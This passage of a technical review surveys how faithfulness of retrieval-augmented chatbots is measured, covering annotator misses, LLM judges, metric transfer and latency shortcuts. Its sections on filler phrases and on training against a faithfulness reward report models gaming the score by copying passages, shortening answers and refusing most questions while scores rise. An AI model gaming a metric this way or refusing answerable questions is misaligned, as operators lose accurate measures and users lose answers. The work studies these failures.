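A stricter definition probably explains less. Yu and colleagues count anything the source doesn't entail as an error, but Niu and colleagues had already told their annotators to mark unmentioned facts and inferred details. About a third of the 3,540 new spans are faulty numbers or logic, or details from the model's memory, and most of these would count as errors under the original rule too. In one source, for example, an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the answer gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". Most of the other new spans are overgeneralisations and inferences stated as fact, and a more lenient reader could have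 accepted some of those.

The original annotators had marked no errors in 676 of the answers with new errors. If few answers went from unfaithful to faithful, the share of unfaithful answers rose from roughly 37% to 62%. On the new labels, a useless detector that flags every answer would then have an F1 of about 0.77, higher than the verifier HHEM (0.724) and the span detector LettuceDetect (0.681). RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues' own system, scored 0.845 with its default judge. With GLM-4.7 as the judge, it scored 0.795, and its precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly nine in ten answers.

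*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that people miss errors, because the researchers separated combined errors before they rechecked anything. They started from DeFacto, a collection of summaries whose annotators had explained what was wrong with each one. They split explanations that covered several errors and corrected faulty ones, which gave 1,627 separate errors.

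They then had GPT-4o propose as many further errors as it could, and they reviewed its proposals themselves. This raised the total number of errors by 31%, to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries that DeFacto's annotators had passed as consistent, 128 contained an error.

The definition doesn't seem to have become much stricter. Peisakhovsky and colleagues count a person's first name as an error if the source omits it, but DeFacto's annotators had objected to first names too. The total rose even though the researchers discarded 181 summaries for which they couldn't decide whether GPT-4o was right. One of these called an accident "serious" when the article said only that the injured needed hospital treatment.

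### Why reviewers miss errors

Chen and colleagues measured how often the TRIVIA+ annotators were right after two rounds of training. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If the labels were a simple yes or no and mistakes were independent, two annotators who agreed would be right with probability

$$\frac{0.77^2}{0.77^2 + 0.23^2} \approx 0.92$$

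The figure should be even higher with four labels, as in TRIVIA+, because two people who are both wrong will often pick different labels. The measured 89% is lower, which suggests that annotators share some mistakes. Adding annotators doesn't remove mistakes they all make.

Chen and colleagues suspect that long sources made annotation difficult. In TRIVIA+, 40.0% of answers with sources under 1,000 characters are labeled unfaithful, compared with 27.8% of those with sources over 5,000. Annotators may have missed more errors in long documents, but it is also possible that models make fewer errors there or that the mix of questions explains the difference. For example, half of the answers to DROP, whose questions require reasoning about a paragraph, were unfaithful.

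All six detectors that Chen and colleagues compared by source length also did worse on the longest sources than on the shortest, with F1 falling by 0.09 to 0.23. Some of that drop occurs because fewer answers from the longest sources were unfaithful, which tends to lower F1. A detector that flagged every answer would lose about 0.14 between the same two groups.

Even experts miss errors that a colleague finds. In *Are LLMs Better Than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two experts, both co-authors, labeled texts independently and then discussed their differences. Of the labels that changed during the discussion, 69.3% went from consistent to inconsistent, because one expert had found an error that the other had missed. If the experts had just applied different standards, the changes might have been split more evenly between the two directions.

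Crowd workers with no special training did much worse. Three of them labelled each of 400 texts, and their agreement was barely better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.074). Of the texts that all three labelled consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original labels and the experts' final labels.

Many of the missed errors are also small and plausible. In one RAGTruth source, the plaintiff in a lawsuit is called "Joe Doe", and the model's answer changes this to "John Doe", the usual placeholder name. A reader who expects "John" can easily miss the change.

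Having a model help the reviewers only partly solves this problem, because models overlook plausible details too. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 errors that GPT-4o missed. In 102 of them, the summary added a true fact that was not in the source. For example, an article might say that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary might correctly name the asteroid as Ryugu.

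The researchers then replaced such facts with similar but false ones, and GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the altered versions. It could evidently recognize unsupported details of this kind, but was much less likely to flag them when they matched what it had learned in training. GPT-4o also proposed the new errors for Peisakhovsky and colleagues' collection, so the final labels probably still omit some true but unsupported details. For a company chatbot, the equivalent would be claim (d), that further unused days are paid out, if the company did in fact pay them out.

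Citations give readers another reason not to check. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, argue that a link to a long video mostly just makes a claim look trustworthy, because hardly anyone will search the video for one detail. An invented percentage or name can make the claim sound even better sourced. They didn't measure users' trust, so this remains an argument about how people behave. There is more evidence that citations often don't deserve trust. They cite a 2023 study by Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements from generative search engines.

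### Correction or persuasion

When a reviewer agrees with a model that an answer contains an error, the error may be real, or the model's explanation may have persuaded the reviewer to see one that isn't there. Rechecking with a model's help can't easily distinguish these cases.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the summaries in two older datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 summaries for which the two models' verdicts and the original label did not all match. They could see the original label, each model's explanation and the words it flagged.

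When the two models agreed with each other but not with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 in SummEval (87%). The reviewers also sided with Gemini in 26 of the 31 cases where it flagged a summary that both GPT-5 Mini and the original label had passed.

The comparison was uneven because the models gave reasons and the original labels came with none. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the explanations can influence a reviewer's decision. The reviewers also used their own definitions of hallucination rather than the rules behind the original labels, so some of the changes may reflect a different standard.

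Nahum and colleagues used GPT-4 and PaLM 2 to pick out texts on which the models disagreed with the original label. Experts then saw only the texts, in no particular order, so the models could not have persuaded them that a label was wrong. The experts found that between 6% and 21% of the labels in samples from four collections were wrong.

The blind experts sided with the models less often, in about 28% to 62% of the disagreements, depending on the collection. The blind study used older models and different texts, so the gap between these figures and Atasoy and colleagues' 71% and 87% doesn't measure persuasion. To measure persuasion, researchers could hide the explanations from a random half of the reviewers. They could also mix in false objections and count how many the reviewers accept.

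Without such a test, agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that their verdicts are correct. In a sample of 150 summaries, two of Peisakhovsky and colleagues' reviewers independently gave the same verdict on 88% of GPT-4o's proposals, but the wording of those proposals could have persuaded them both.

Rechecking only the disagreements also favours the models used to find them, even if the reviewers work blind. Every correction moves a label towards those models' predictions, while labels remain uncorrected where the models and the original annotators were both wrong. With Nahum and colleagues' corrected labels, GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. Because the experts worked blind, GPT-4 was better than the old labels suggested, but the new figure is probably somewhat too high. The remedy is to also recheck a random sample of the cases where the models and annotators agreed. Yu and colleagues'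 sample of 70 such cases is small.

### Clinical trial summaries

People sometimes notice unsupported claims that an automated score misses. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the results of 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers. An annotator compared 51 of the summaries with the trial records and rated six aspects of each summary from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The lowest average rating was 1.55, for unsupported claims. The next lowest was 2.29, for the accuracy of numbers and other facts.

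Williams also scored each sentence with a small entailment model, using the trial record as the source. A summary's average entailment probability had a rank correlation of 0.30 with its overall human rating (0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match in order) and −0.06 with its rating for unsupported claims.

Williams explains this by pointing out that the record may not support a plausible sentence but may not contradict it either. For example, a summary might describe how a drug works when the record doesn't. But an entailment model is supposed to class such a sentence as neutral and give it a low entailment probability, so the explanation seems incomplete.

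The model may have performed poorly on trial records. The average entailment probability was only 0.16 to 0.25 for the three chatbots, so the model probably gave low scores to many supported sentences too. Unsupported sentences could then not have scored much lower.

The sample is also small, with one annotator and 51 summaries, and the result is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.2. Even so, operators shouldn't assume that an entailment score tracks unsupported claims without first testing it on their own documents.

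The problem also affects Williams's attempt to improve the summaries. Adding abstracts of related research to the prompts raised the average entailment probability by 0.0125, a statistically significant increase across 1,800 pairs of summaries. But the score didn't track unsupported claims, the most serious fault, so we can't tell from the increase whether they became rarer.

### Overstated claims in generative search

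Unsupported generalisations were the largest group of errors that Yu and colleagues added to RAGTruth. Recent LLM judges disagree about claims that exaggerate the source, which are a similar kind of error.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello put 2,109 questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searched for YouTube videos and answered from them. They collected 11,943 claims that each cited a single video. Three LLM judges compared every claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The ranges in the table cover medical, economic and general questions.

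| Judge | Claims flagged | Most common reason, as a share of its flags |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2–18.7% | Overstated, 60–66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8–6.0% | Unverifiable, 58–82% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7–6.5% | Unverifiable, 68–82% |

All three judges had the same prompt, which defined an overstated claim as one that exaggerates the certainty or scope of the evidence, but they applied that definition very differently. On general questions, nearly all of the gap between the judges' rates comes from overstated claims. Without those claims, GPT-5.2's rate would fall from 18.7% to about 7.4%, and the other two judges' rates would be about 5.6% and 5.8%.

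Suppose a leave policy says that managers "normally" approve requests to carry over leave, and a chatbot tells an employee that their manager will approve the request. The missing "normally" matters if the manager refuses. GPT-5.2 would probably flag the answer, and the other two might pass it as a fair summary.

The human annotations were inconclusive. One annotator labelled 102 claims and accepted 12 that GPT-5.2 had flagged, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello interpret as borderline cases of overstatement. The other labelled 101 claims and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 94.1% of them. GPT-5.2 missed one of the 46 claims this annotator considered unsupported and flagged five that the annotator considered supported.

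Both samples were also poorly suited to comparing strict and lenient judges. Gemini 3 Flash had flagged half of the claims in each sample, although it flagged only about one claim in twenty overall. The samples therefore contain relatively few claims that GPT-5.2 flagged and Gemini 3 Flash passed, and those are the claims that would show whether the stricter judge was right. Gemini 3 Flash also belongs to the same family as the system it was judging, but this probably doesn't explain its leniency, since Grok was about as lenient.

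Before choosing a judge, an operator should decide whether overstatement counts as an error, and have people label some borderline answers under that rule.

The judges flagged some claims only because they lacked the relevant evidence. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash direct access to the videos for 997 claims, about half of which had been judged unsupported from the text alone. With the videos, it accepted about 125 more claims, equal to a quarter of the unsupported ones, partly because some of the evidence was visible on screen but absent from the transcript. The operator of a text chatbot could get the same kind of false alarm by giving the judge a shortened version of the passages the chatbot received.

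## Why a high score can mislead

An operator whose chatbot averages 0.95 on a faithfulness metric can conclude that it is well grounded only if the checker works on the operator's own material and the score measures what the operator cares about. If people have been adjusting the chatbot to raise the score, the score must also mean the same thing as it did before the adjustments.

### Whether the checker works on this material

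Operators often pick a metric because it did well on a published dataset. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tests whether such results carry over to other datasets by running eight automatic metrics on AttributionBench. This benchmark combines four datasets in which people judged whether the cited evidence supports a sentence from a generated answer.

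The table gives the AUC for four of the scorers. Two are entailment models, one trained on general text and the other on fact-checking data. BERTScore compares the embeddings of the words in two texts, so it measures how similar the texts are rather than whether one supports the other.

| Dataset | General entailment model | Fact-checking entailment model | MiniCheck | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
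| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.904 | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.692 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.531 | 0.720 | 0.852 | 0.909 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.822 | 0.765 | 0.783 | 0.838 |
| ExpertQA | 0.565 | 0.608 | 0.577 | 0.569 |

The general entailment model is the best of the eight metrics on AttributedQA but barely better than chance on LFQA. BERTScore is second from last on AttributedQA and the best on LFQA.

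The general entailment model collapsed on LFQA, but the fact-checking one reached 0.720, so the failure isn't common to all entailment models. Long answers don't fully explain it, because the general model had the highest AUC of the eight (0.800) on HAGRID, a separate collection of long answers. Long evidence may be the cause, since LFQA's evidence runs to about 320 words while HAGRID's consists of short quotes. But letting the model read 512 tokens instead of 256 didn't help.

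BERTScore's 0.909 is also less reassuring than it looks. A similarity measure can do well only if the unsupported sentences are worded differently from the evidence. Claim (d), that any further unused days are paid out, shares much of its vocabulary with P1, so it could easily get a high BERTScore.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that other metrics also do better when surface features are enough to predict the human label. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from features such as word overlap. Summaries were "easy" if the classifier was confidently right about them and "hard" if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics they tested, including an LLM judge, did worse on the hard summaries. Some of that drop may come from mistakes in the human labels, since a mislabeled summary is more likely to be classed as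 hard. Still, unsupported inferences reuse the words of the passages, so many are probably hard cases.

A checker's average over several datasets is not a safe guide. Ding and colleagues chose the scorer with the best average on three of the datasets, used it on the fourth, and measured how much AUC they lost compared with the best scorer for that dataset. When LFQA was the fourth dataset, this meant using the general entailment model and losing 0.378. When it was AttributedQA, it meant using BERTScore and losing 0.212. In the other two cases the choice was MiniCheck, and the losses were small:

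$$\frac{0.378 + 0.212 + 0.055 + 0.041}{4} \approx 0.172$$

Always using MiniCheck would have lost only 0.044 on average, the least of the eight. That makes it a sensible default, but the two figures aren't quite comparable, because identifying MiniCheck as the best choice required results from all four datasets.

An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided the collapse, with AUCs from 0.73 to 0.92, but it cost about 100 times as much, wasn't the best scorer on every dataset, and gave no usable score for 15% of the items.

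Ding and colleagues recommend comparing candidate checkers on a labelled sample of the material they will be used on. For a company chatbot, people would label claims from its real answers, using the operator's own rule about inferences. A sample of 200 claims is enough to reject a checker that is close to guessing, but not to choose between two good ones. If 30 of those claims are unsupported, a measured AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way. The labelling also needs care, because people miss errors.

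### Faithful answers to wrong passages

Even a perfect checker gives the highest score to an answer that repeats an outdated passage, such as P1 after the company raises its carry-over limit.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that finding false claims matters more than finding unfaithful ones. Their method, FRANQ, estimates the probability that a claim is true by treating faithful and unfaithful claims separately:

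$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful}) \, P(\text{true} \mid \text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful}) \, P(\text{true} \mid \text{unfaithful})$$

FRANQ gets the probability that the claim is faithful from the verifier AlignScore. For long answers, its other estimates come from the chatbot's own model. If the claim is faithful, FRANQ uses the probability that the model gave to the claim's words with the passages in its prompt. If the claim is unfaithful, it presumably came from the model's memory, so FRANQ uses the probability that the model gives to the same words without the passages. The main version then uses a few hundred labelled claims to convert these raw numbers into estimates of how often such claims are true.

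Suppose the chatbot adds that UK employees have a legal right to paid holiday, which is true but isn't in P1 to P3. AlignScore might put the chance that this claim is faithful at 0.1, and the same for claim (d). A faithfulness metric would treat the two claims alike. With invented values for the other terms, FRANQ would separate them:

- Legal right to holiday: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.945
- Claim (d): 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45

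This works when the model's training data covers the subject. The data doesn't cover whether this particular company pays out leave, so the 0.4 for claim (d) reflects how closely the claim resembles text in that data. FRANQ is also unlikely to detect that P1 is out of date, because the new limit was never in the training data.

To test FRANQ on wrong passages, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o add plausible errors, such as altered dates and places, to half of the retrieved passages. A three-billion-parameter Llama model then answered general-knowledge questions from the passages. The researchers measured how well each method ranked wrong answers first for rejection, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. AlignScore alone scored −0.028, so faithfulness was no better than random at finding wrong answers in this test, while FRANQ scored 0.478.

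Most of that gain seems to come from the model's memory or its uncertainty, not from combining them with faithfulness. The probability without the passages scored 0.412 by itself, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, scored 0.447. A different component worked best when passages were corrupted, but an operator would have to know about the corruption to switch to it.

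For private documents, checking the documents themselves is more practical. An operator can compare the indexed copies with the current versions and keep a set of test questions whose reference answers staff update whenever a policy changes. The operator can then report correctness on those questions separately from faithfulness. If correctness falls while faithfulness stays high, the retrieved passages are the likely cause.

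### True answers that score badly

A score can also be low because the chatbot says true things that its sources leave out. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in open-domain question answering, where a model answers general questions and researchers compare its answers with short reference answers. If the reference is only a name, almost any added detail goes beyond it.

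The study used 900 answers from three small models. A human annotator marked an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific claim, which gave 401 hallucinated answers and 499 correct ones. Automated labellers then judged the same answers. The LLM judges among them did so twice, first with a prompt about faithfulness to the reference and then with one about factual correctness.

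| Labeller | Correct answers flagged, of 499 | Hallucinated answers missed, of 401 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 54 | 58 |

Under the standard of factual correctness, the entailment model wrongly flagged 94% of the correct answers. Extra detail caused a large share of the LLM judges' false alarms. In a follow-up test with the faithfulness prompt, removing the elaborations from a set of answers reduced the share of correct answers flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%.

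These count as errors only if the goal is correctness. Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness is often the right target for RAG systems, and full passages support far more detail than a one-line reference does. The result is a reason not to use a faithfulness metric to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong.

Given the same faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged more than four times as many correct answers as Claude Opus 4.7 did. Claude seems to have mostly judged whether the answers were true. This matters for RAG systems too, because an operator who uses Claude as a judge could get a high faithfulness score for a chatbot that often answers correctly from memory.

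Judge models may also rely on what they learned in training over the retrieved passages. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o mini Wikipedia articles altered to contain false information. It scored a true but unsupported summary above a false but supported one in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2%. The effect is small and the model is old, but a company with an unusual leave policy should include questions about the unusual parts in its labelled sample.

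### Raising the score with filler

Some metrics respond to wording that has nothing to do with whether the source supports the text. Ramprasad and Wallace found phrases common in highly rated summaries and added them to other summaries. One was the fragment "the document discusses", and another asserted that the summary was consistent with the document.

Adding a phrase such as "The document discusses" raised scores from the older entailment metric SummaC and three trained verifiers by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as when people corrected real errors. In one hand-picked example, adding those words to a claim that water has "structural memory" raised its MiniCheck score from 0.005 to 0.49.

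Few developers would add this phrase on purpose, but they can end up with something similar by accident. If a team tries fifty prompts and keeps the one with the highest average score, a prompt that makes the chatbot begin each answer with "According to the policy documents" could win because of those opening words. Checking each claim separately may help if the step that splits answers into claims removes the phrase.

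The filler barely affected the LLM judge in the study. But the judge sometimes relied on information from its training rather than the retrieved documents, so it makes sense to use it together with a verifier. If a new prompt raises only the verifier's score, someone should read a sample of answers before treating the change as an improvement.

### Training a chatbot to score well

Developers can also use a faithfulness score as a training reward, which optimizes the model for the score much more strongly. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) did this with several small models in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a verifier accepted as supported by the passages.

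A model can raise this reward by copying. Before training, the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied from the passages. If $s_a$ is the share of its own sentences that are supported, $s_c$ is the same share for copied sentences, and $\rho$ is the proportion of sentences that it copies, the reward is

$$R = s_a + \rho \, (s_c - s_a)$$

Suppose 90% of the sentences a model writes itself and 98% of the sentences it copies are supported. If the share of copied sentences rises from 40% to 80%, the reward rises from 0.932 to 0.964, even though the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable than before.

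The table shows the results of training Qwen3.5-9B. Plain training has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above average. One variant adds a penalty for drifting from the original model, and another adds one for copying. An "empty" sentence is one that the verifier accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the model's answer.

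| Training | Score | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Plain | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Training without a copying penalty produced a nearly perfect score and answers of about 14 words, most of them copied. With the penalty, the model avoided errors in other ways. It refused almost two-thirds of the questions and still scored higher than before training.

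Copying is sometimes appropriate. Quoting P1 word for word works well for an employee who asks about the carry-over limit, and Pham and colleagues accept that some applications prefer quotation. But the copied sentence may not answer the question, and the fall in exact match from 45.5% to 27.6% suggests that this happened often.

One proposed solution, Authored-Sentence Credit, rewards a sentence only if the passages support it, the model didn't copy it, and it says more than the question does. It also compares individual sentences during training, so that a copied sentence doesn't benefit from appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, it reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own.

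The average faithfulness scores from those experiments were a poor guide to quality. Training with the drift penalty gave the highest score, 92.7%, compared with 90.6% for Authored-Sentence Credit and 83.5% for the untrained models. But two LLM judges preferred the untrained models' answers to those from drift-penalty training, and rated those from Authored-Sentence Credit about equal to the untrained models'. Authored-Sentence Credit also made the models refuse less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer, which is a problem for policy chatbots because they should refuse in those cases.

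Most operators don't train their own models, but choosing prompts or models by their score favors the same shortcuts as training on it, though less strongly. Operators can watch for these shortcuts by recording, next to the score, the answer length, the share of copied words and the refusal rate, which all take little compute.

### Measuring completeness beside faithfulness

A vague answer can be perfectly faithful. Suppose an employee asks how many unused days they can keep and for how long. A good answer needs the five-day limit from P1 and the expiry date from P2. The table compares several possible answers, with (c) counted as unsupported.

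| Answer | Faithfulness | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| Claims (a) and (b) | 1.0 | 2 of 2 |
| Claims (a) to (d) | 0.5 | 2 of 2 |
| Claim (a) alone | 1.0 | 1 of 2 |
| "The company has rules about carrying over leave." | 1.0 | 0 of 2 |
| P3, copied in full | 1.0 | 0 of 2 |

The second column shows which answer contains invented claims, and the third shows which answers are useless. To fill in the third column, someone must first list the facts needed to answer each test question. That takes work, but a list for a few hundred common questions stays useful until the documents change.

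Counting the facts in an answer is easier, but it measures something different. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write accurate long answers. The main reward was again the share of supported claims, though they checked the claims against web search results instead of retrieved passages.

With that reward alone, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. The researchers then added a reward for the *number* of supported claims. Both the share and the number rose further, but the preference rate fell to 36.9%. The model was padding its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney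 and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Replacing the reward for quantity with one for relevance and overall quality raised the preference rate to 54.4%, with 68.1% of claims supported. The change sacrificed very little accuracy to produce answers that people might want to read, at least if GPT-4o's preferences are a fair guide. The researchers did no human evaluation.

A simpler safeguard is to give no credit to an answer that avoids the question. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) counts such answers as inaccurate even if every sentence is grounded. This lowered models' final scores by 1% to 5%. For a chatbot in use, the rule needs an exception for questions that the documents don't answer, or it will penalize correct refusals.

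### Judges from the same family

Choosing a chatbot by its score is also unreliable if the judge favours text from its own model or related ones. An operator who compares four models and picks the highest scorer might in effect be choosing the one most like the judge.

The evidence that judge models favor their own answers is mixed. In the FACTS Grounding tests, models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges ranked the same answers, so a difference in quality can't easily explain the gap. The judges did not know which model had written each answer, and revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names offers little protection. The judges may favor text that resembles what they would have written.

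Other studies found little or no self-preference among judge models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adjusted for human ratings of the same answers and found no measurable self-preference in any of the three model families it examined. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, two judges ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model with the fewest hallucinations, while Gemini itself ranked o3-mini first and its own answers second.

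*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) is closer to a RAG operator's situation because it planted errors that contradicted the source. Judges were about as good at catching these errors in answers from their own model as in answers from others (a difference of 0.5 percentage points, well within the margin of error). But when an answer had avoided the planted error, a judge from the same model flagged it 4.3 points less often than other judges did. The judge was raising fewer false alarms if those answers had no other mistakes, and being lenient if they did. Either way, a judge from the same model raises the chatbot's score for a reason unrelated to how the chatbot uses its retrieved passages.

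The choice of judge can matter even without family bias. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the documents only partly answer, found a small difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and another model when Haiku was also the judge. The difference disappeared when Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Haiku as the judge. Sonnet found many more added claims in both models' answers, and the increase was larger for Haiku's. The first judge could have shown self-preference, or Haiku's additions could have been harder to spot.

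Similar averages can also hide disagreement about individual answers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared faithfulness scores from two judge models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 50 questions. The averages were 0.879 and 0.860, but a third of the scores differed by more than 0.1, and the rank correlation between the judges was only 0.38 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings). An operator using the scores to decide which answers to investigate could therefore get quite different lists from the two judges.

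Using a judge from a different model family than the chatbot is an easy precaution, and running a second judge on a subset of answers gives some idea of how much the choice of judge matters. But two judges can share the same mistakes. When Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 answers, the models agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.83) and much less with the human labels (about 0.47). An operator who compared only the two judges would have missed this problem. A human-labelled sample can reveal it, and also lets the operator estimate each judge's error rate and correct the average score for it.

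## How making a chatbot faster can weaken its grounding

Operators often change a running chatbot to make it faster or cheaper, then check whether its answers are still correct. This check can miss a loss of grounding, because a model that has lost some of the retrieved evidence can still answer many questions correctly from what it learned in training.

### Where the time goes

A user of a RAG system waits for the search, then for the model to read the prompt and write its answer one token at a time. *RAGMark* (2026) presents a tool for timing these stages and reports tests of Llama 3 8B with ten Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Embedding the question and searching 9.2 million passages took less than 35 milliseconds. Reading the prompt and producing the first token took 322 milliseconds, and writing the rest took 204. Without the passages, those last two steps took 64 and 84 milliseconds,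 so the retrieved text accounted for most of the wait.

Reading can take much longer in commercial systems. According to *Cache-Craft* (2025), reading took 55% of the total time in one RAG system and 76% in another. In the first system, retrieved text made up 60% to 98% of the prompt.

Many shortcuts therefore reduce the work of reading the passages, which are also the evidence for the answer. The table shows what each common shortcut removes and how it could spoil an answer about unused leave.

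| Shortcut | What it removes | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer passages | The lower-ranked passages | P2 is missing, and the model guesses an expiry date |
| No reranking | A second assessment of each passage | A passage about sick leave takes P2's place |
| Compressed prompt | Words or sentences | "Up to" disappears from P1, and five days becomes an entitlement |
| Smaller or quantised model | Some of the model's ability | The model applies P3's rule on accrual to the carry-over limit |
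| Less reasoning | Steps that might catch a mistake | Claim (c) goes out unchecked |
| Reused answer | Searching and reading for the new question | The employee gets last year's limit |
| Quantised KV cache | Precision in the stored form of the passages | The model confuses two dates |

Streaming displays the answer as the model writes it. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports that streaming barely changes the total response time but lets users see the first words sooner. However, users may read an unsupported claim before a check of the complete answer could block it.

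### Fewer passages and no reranking

Rerankers vary greatly in speed. The archive system's developers rejected one that took over 2.5 seconds per question and chose a lighter one that took about a second. In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), reranking increased retrieval time from 0.03 to 0.88 seconds. *ShopEase* (2026), which describes a customer-support system, reports that reranking added 0.1 to 0.2 seconds without improving policy classification. These comparisons measure speed and search quality, not whether answers stay within the retrieved passages.

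Removing a reranker can make a chatbot slower. In the *RAGMark* tests, reranking ten passages took 24 milliseconds, but passing only the best few to the model cut the time to the first token from 322 to 165 milliseconds. ROUGE scores changed by less than 0.02, so *RAGMark* concludes that passing fewer passages didn't sacrifice quality. But ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference answer, which can be high even when the chatbot's answer adds an unsupported claim.

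Bal and Puhan's chatbot scored 0.902 for faithfulness with reranking and 0.897 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. They used DeepEval's default rule, so these scores reflect only whether answers contradicted the retrieved passages. Reranking seemed to give the model fewer irrelevant passages, but it may also have removed some useful ones, since the score for how much of the needed evidence the passages contained fell from 0.887 to 0.852.

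Using fewer passages may help if the operator drops irrelevant ones, since they can distract the model. But it is dangerous to drop the only passage with the answer because, as Chen, Hua and Xiao found, models often answer even when the evidence is missing.

### Compressed passages

Prompt compression keeps all the passages but shortens them. Some methods delete words that seem unimportant, some summarize the text, and some replace it with numerical representations that only the model can use.

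In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025) measured both task performance and grounding. They compressed prompts for Mistral 7B with LLMLingua, which deletes words, and used an LLM judge to check each claim in the answer against the original text. The table gives the results for the full and compressed text.

| Dataset | Task score, full | Task score, compressed | Grounding, full | Grounding, compressed |
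|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC (conversational questions) | 0.869 | 0.846 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| arXiv (summaries of papers) | 0.834 | 0.805 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA (trivia with documents) | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 0.664 | 0.306 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

On QuAC, the task score, measured as the answer's BERTScore similarity to the reference, fell by 3% while grounding fell by nearly half. This score was a poor test of whether the model had the evidence, because removing the passages altogether only lowered it to 0.834. On HotpotQA, the task score was exact match with a short reference answer, and it fell by more than half, so an operator running that test would have noticed the problem.

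LLMLingua had to fit the text into 350 tokens, which is a severe cut for long documents. When the input was only the relevant HotpotQA paragraphs, grounding was 0.75 both with and without compression. Compression may therefore weaken grounding much less when there is less text to cut.

Human annotators found a more mixed pattern. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, tested six compression methods with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and marked hallucinations by hand in 120 answers per type of task. On questions with long contexts, the average share of hallucinated statements in an answer was 8% with the original prompt and 12% to 21% with compression. But with three of the methods, the errors were concentrated in fewer answers, and the share of answers with any hallucination fell from 33% to between 24% and 31%.

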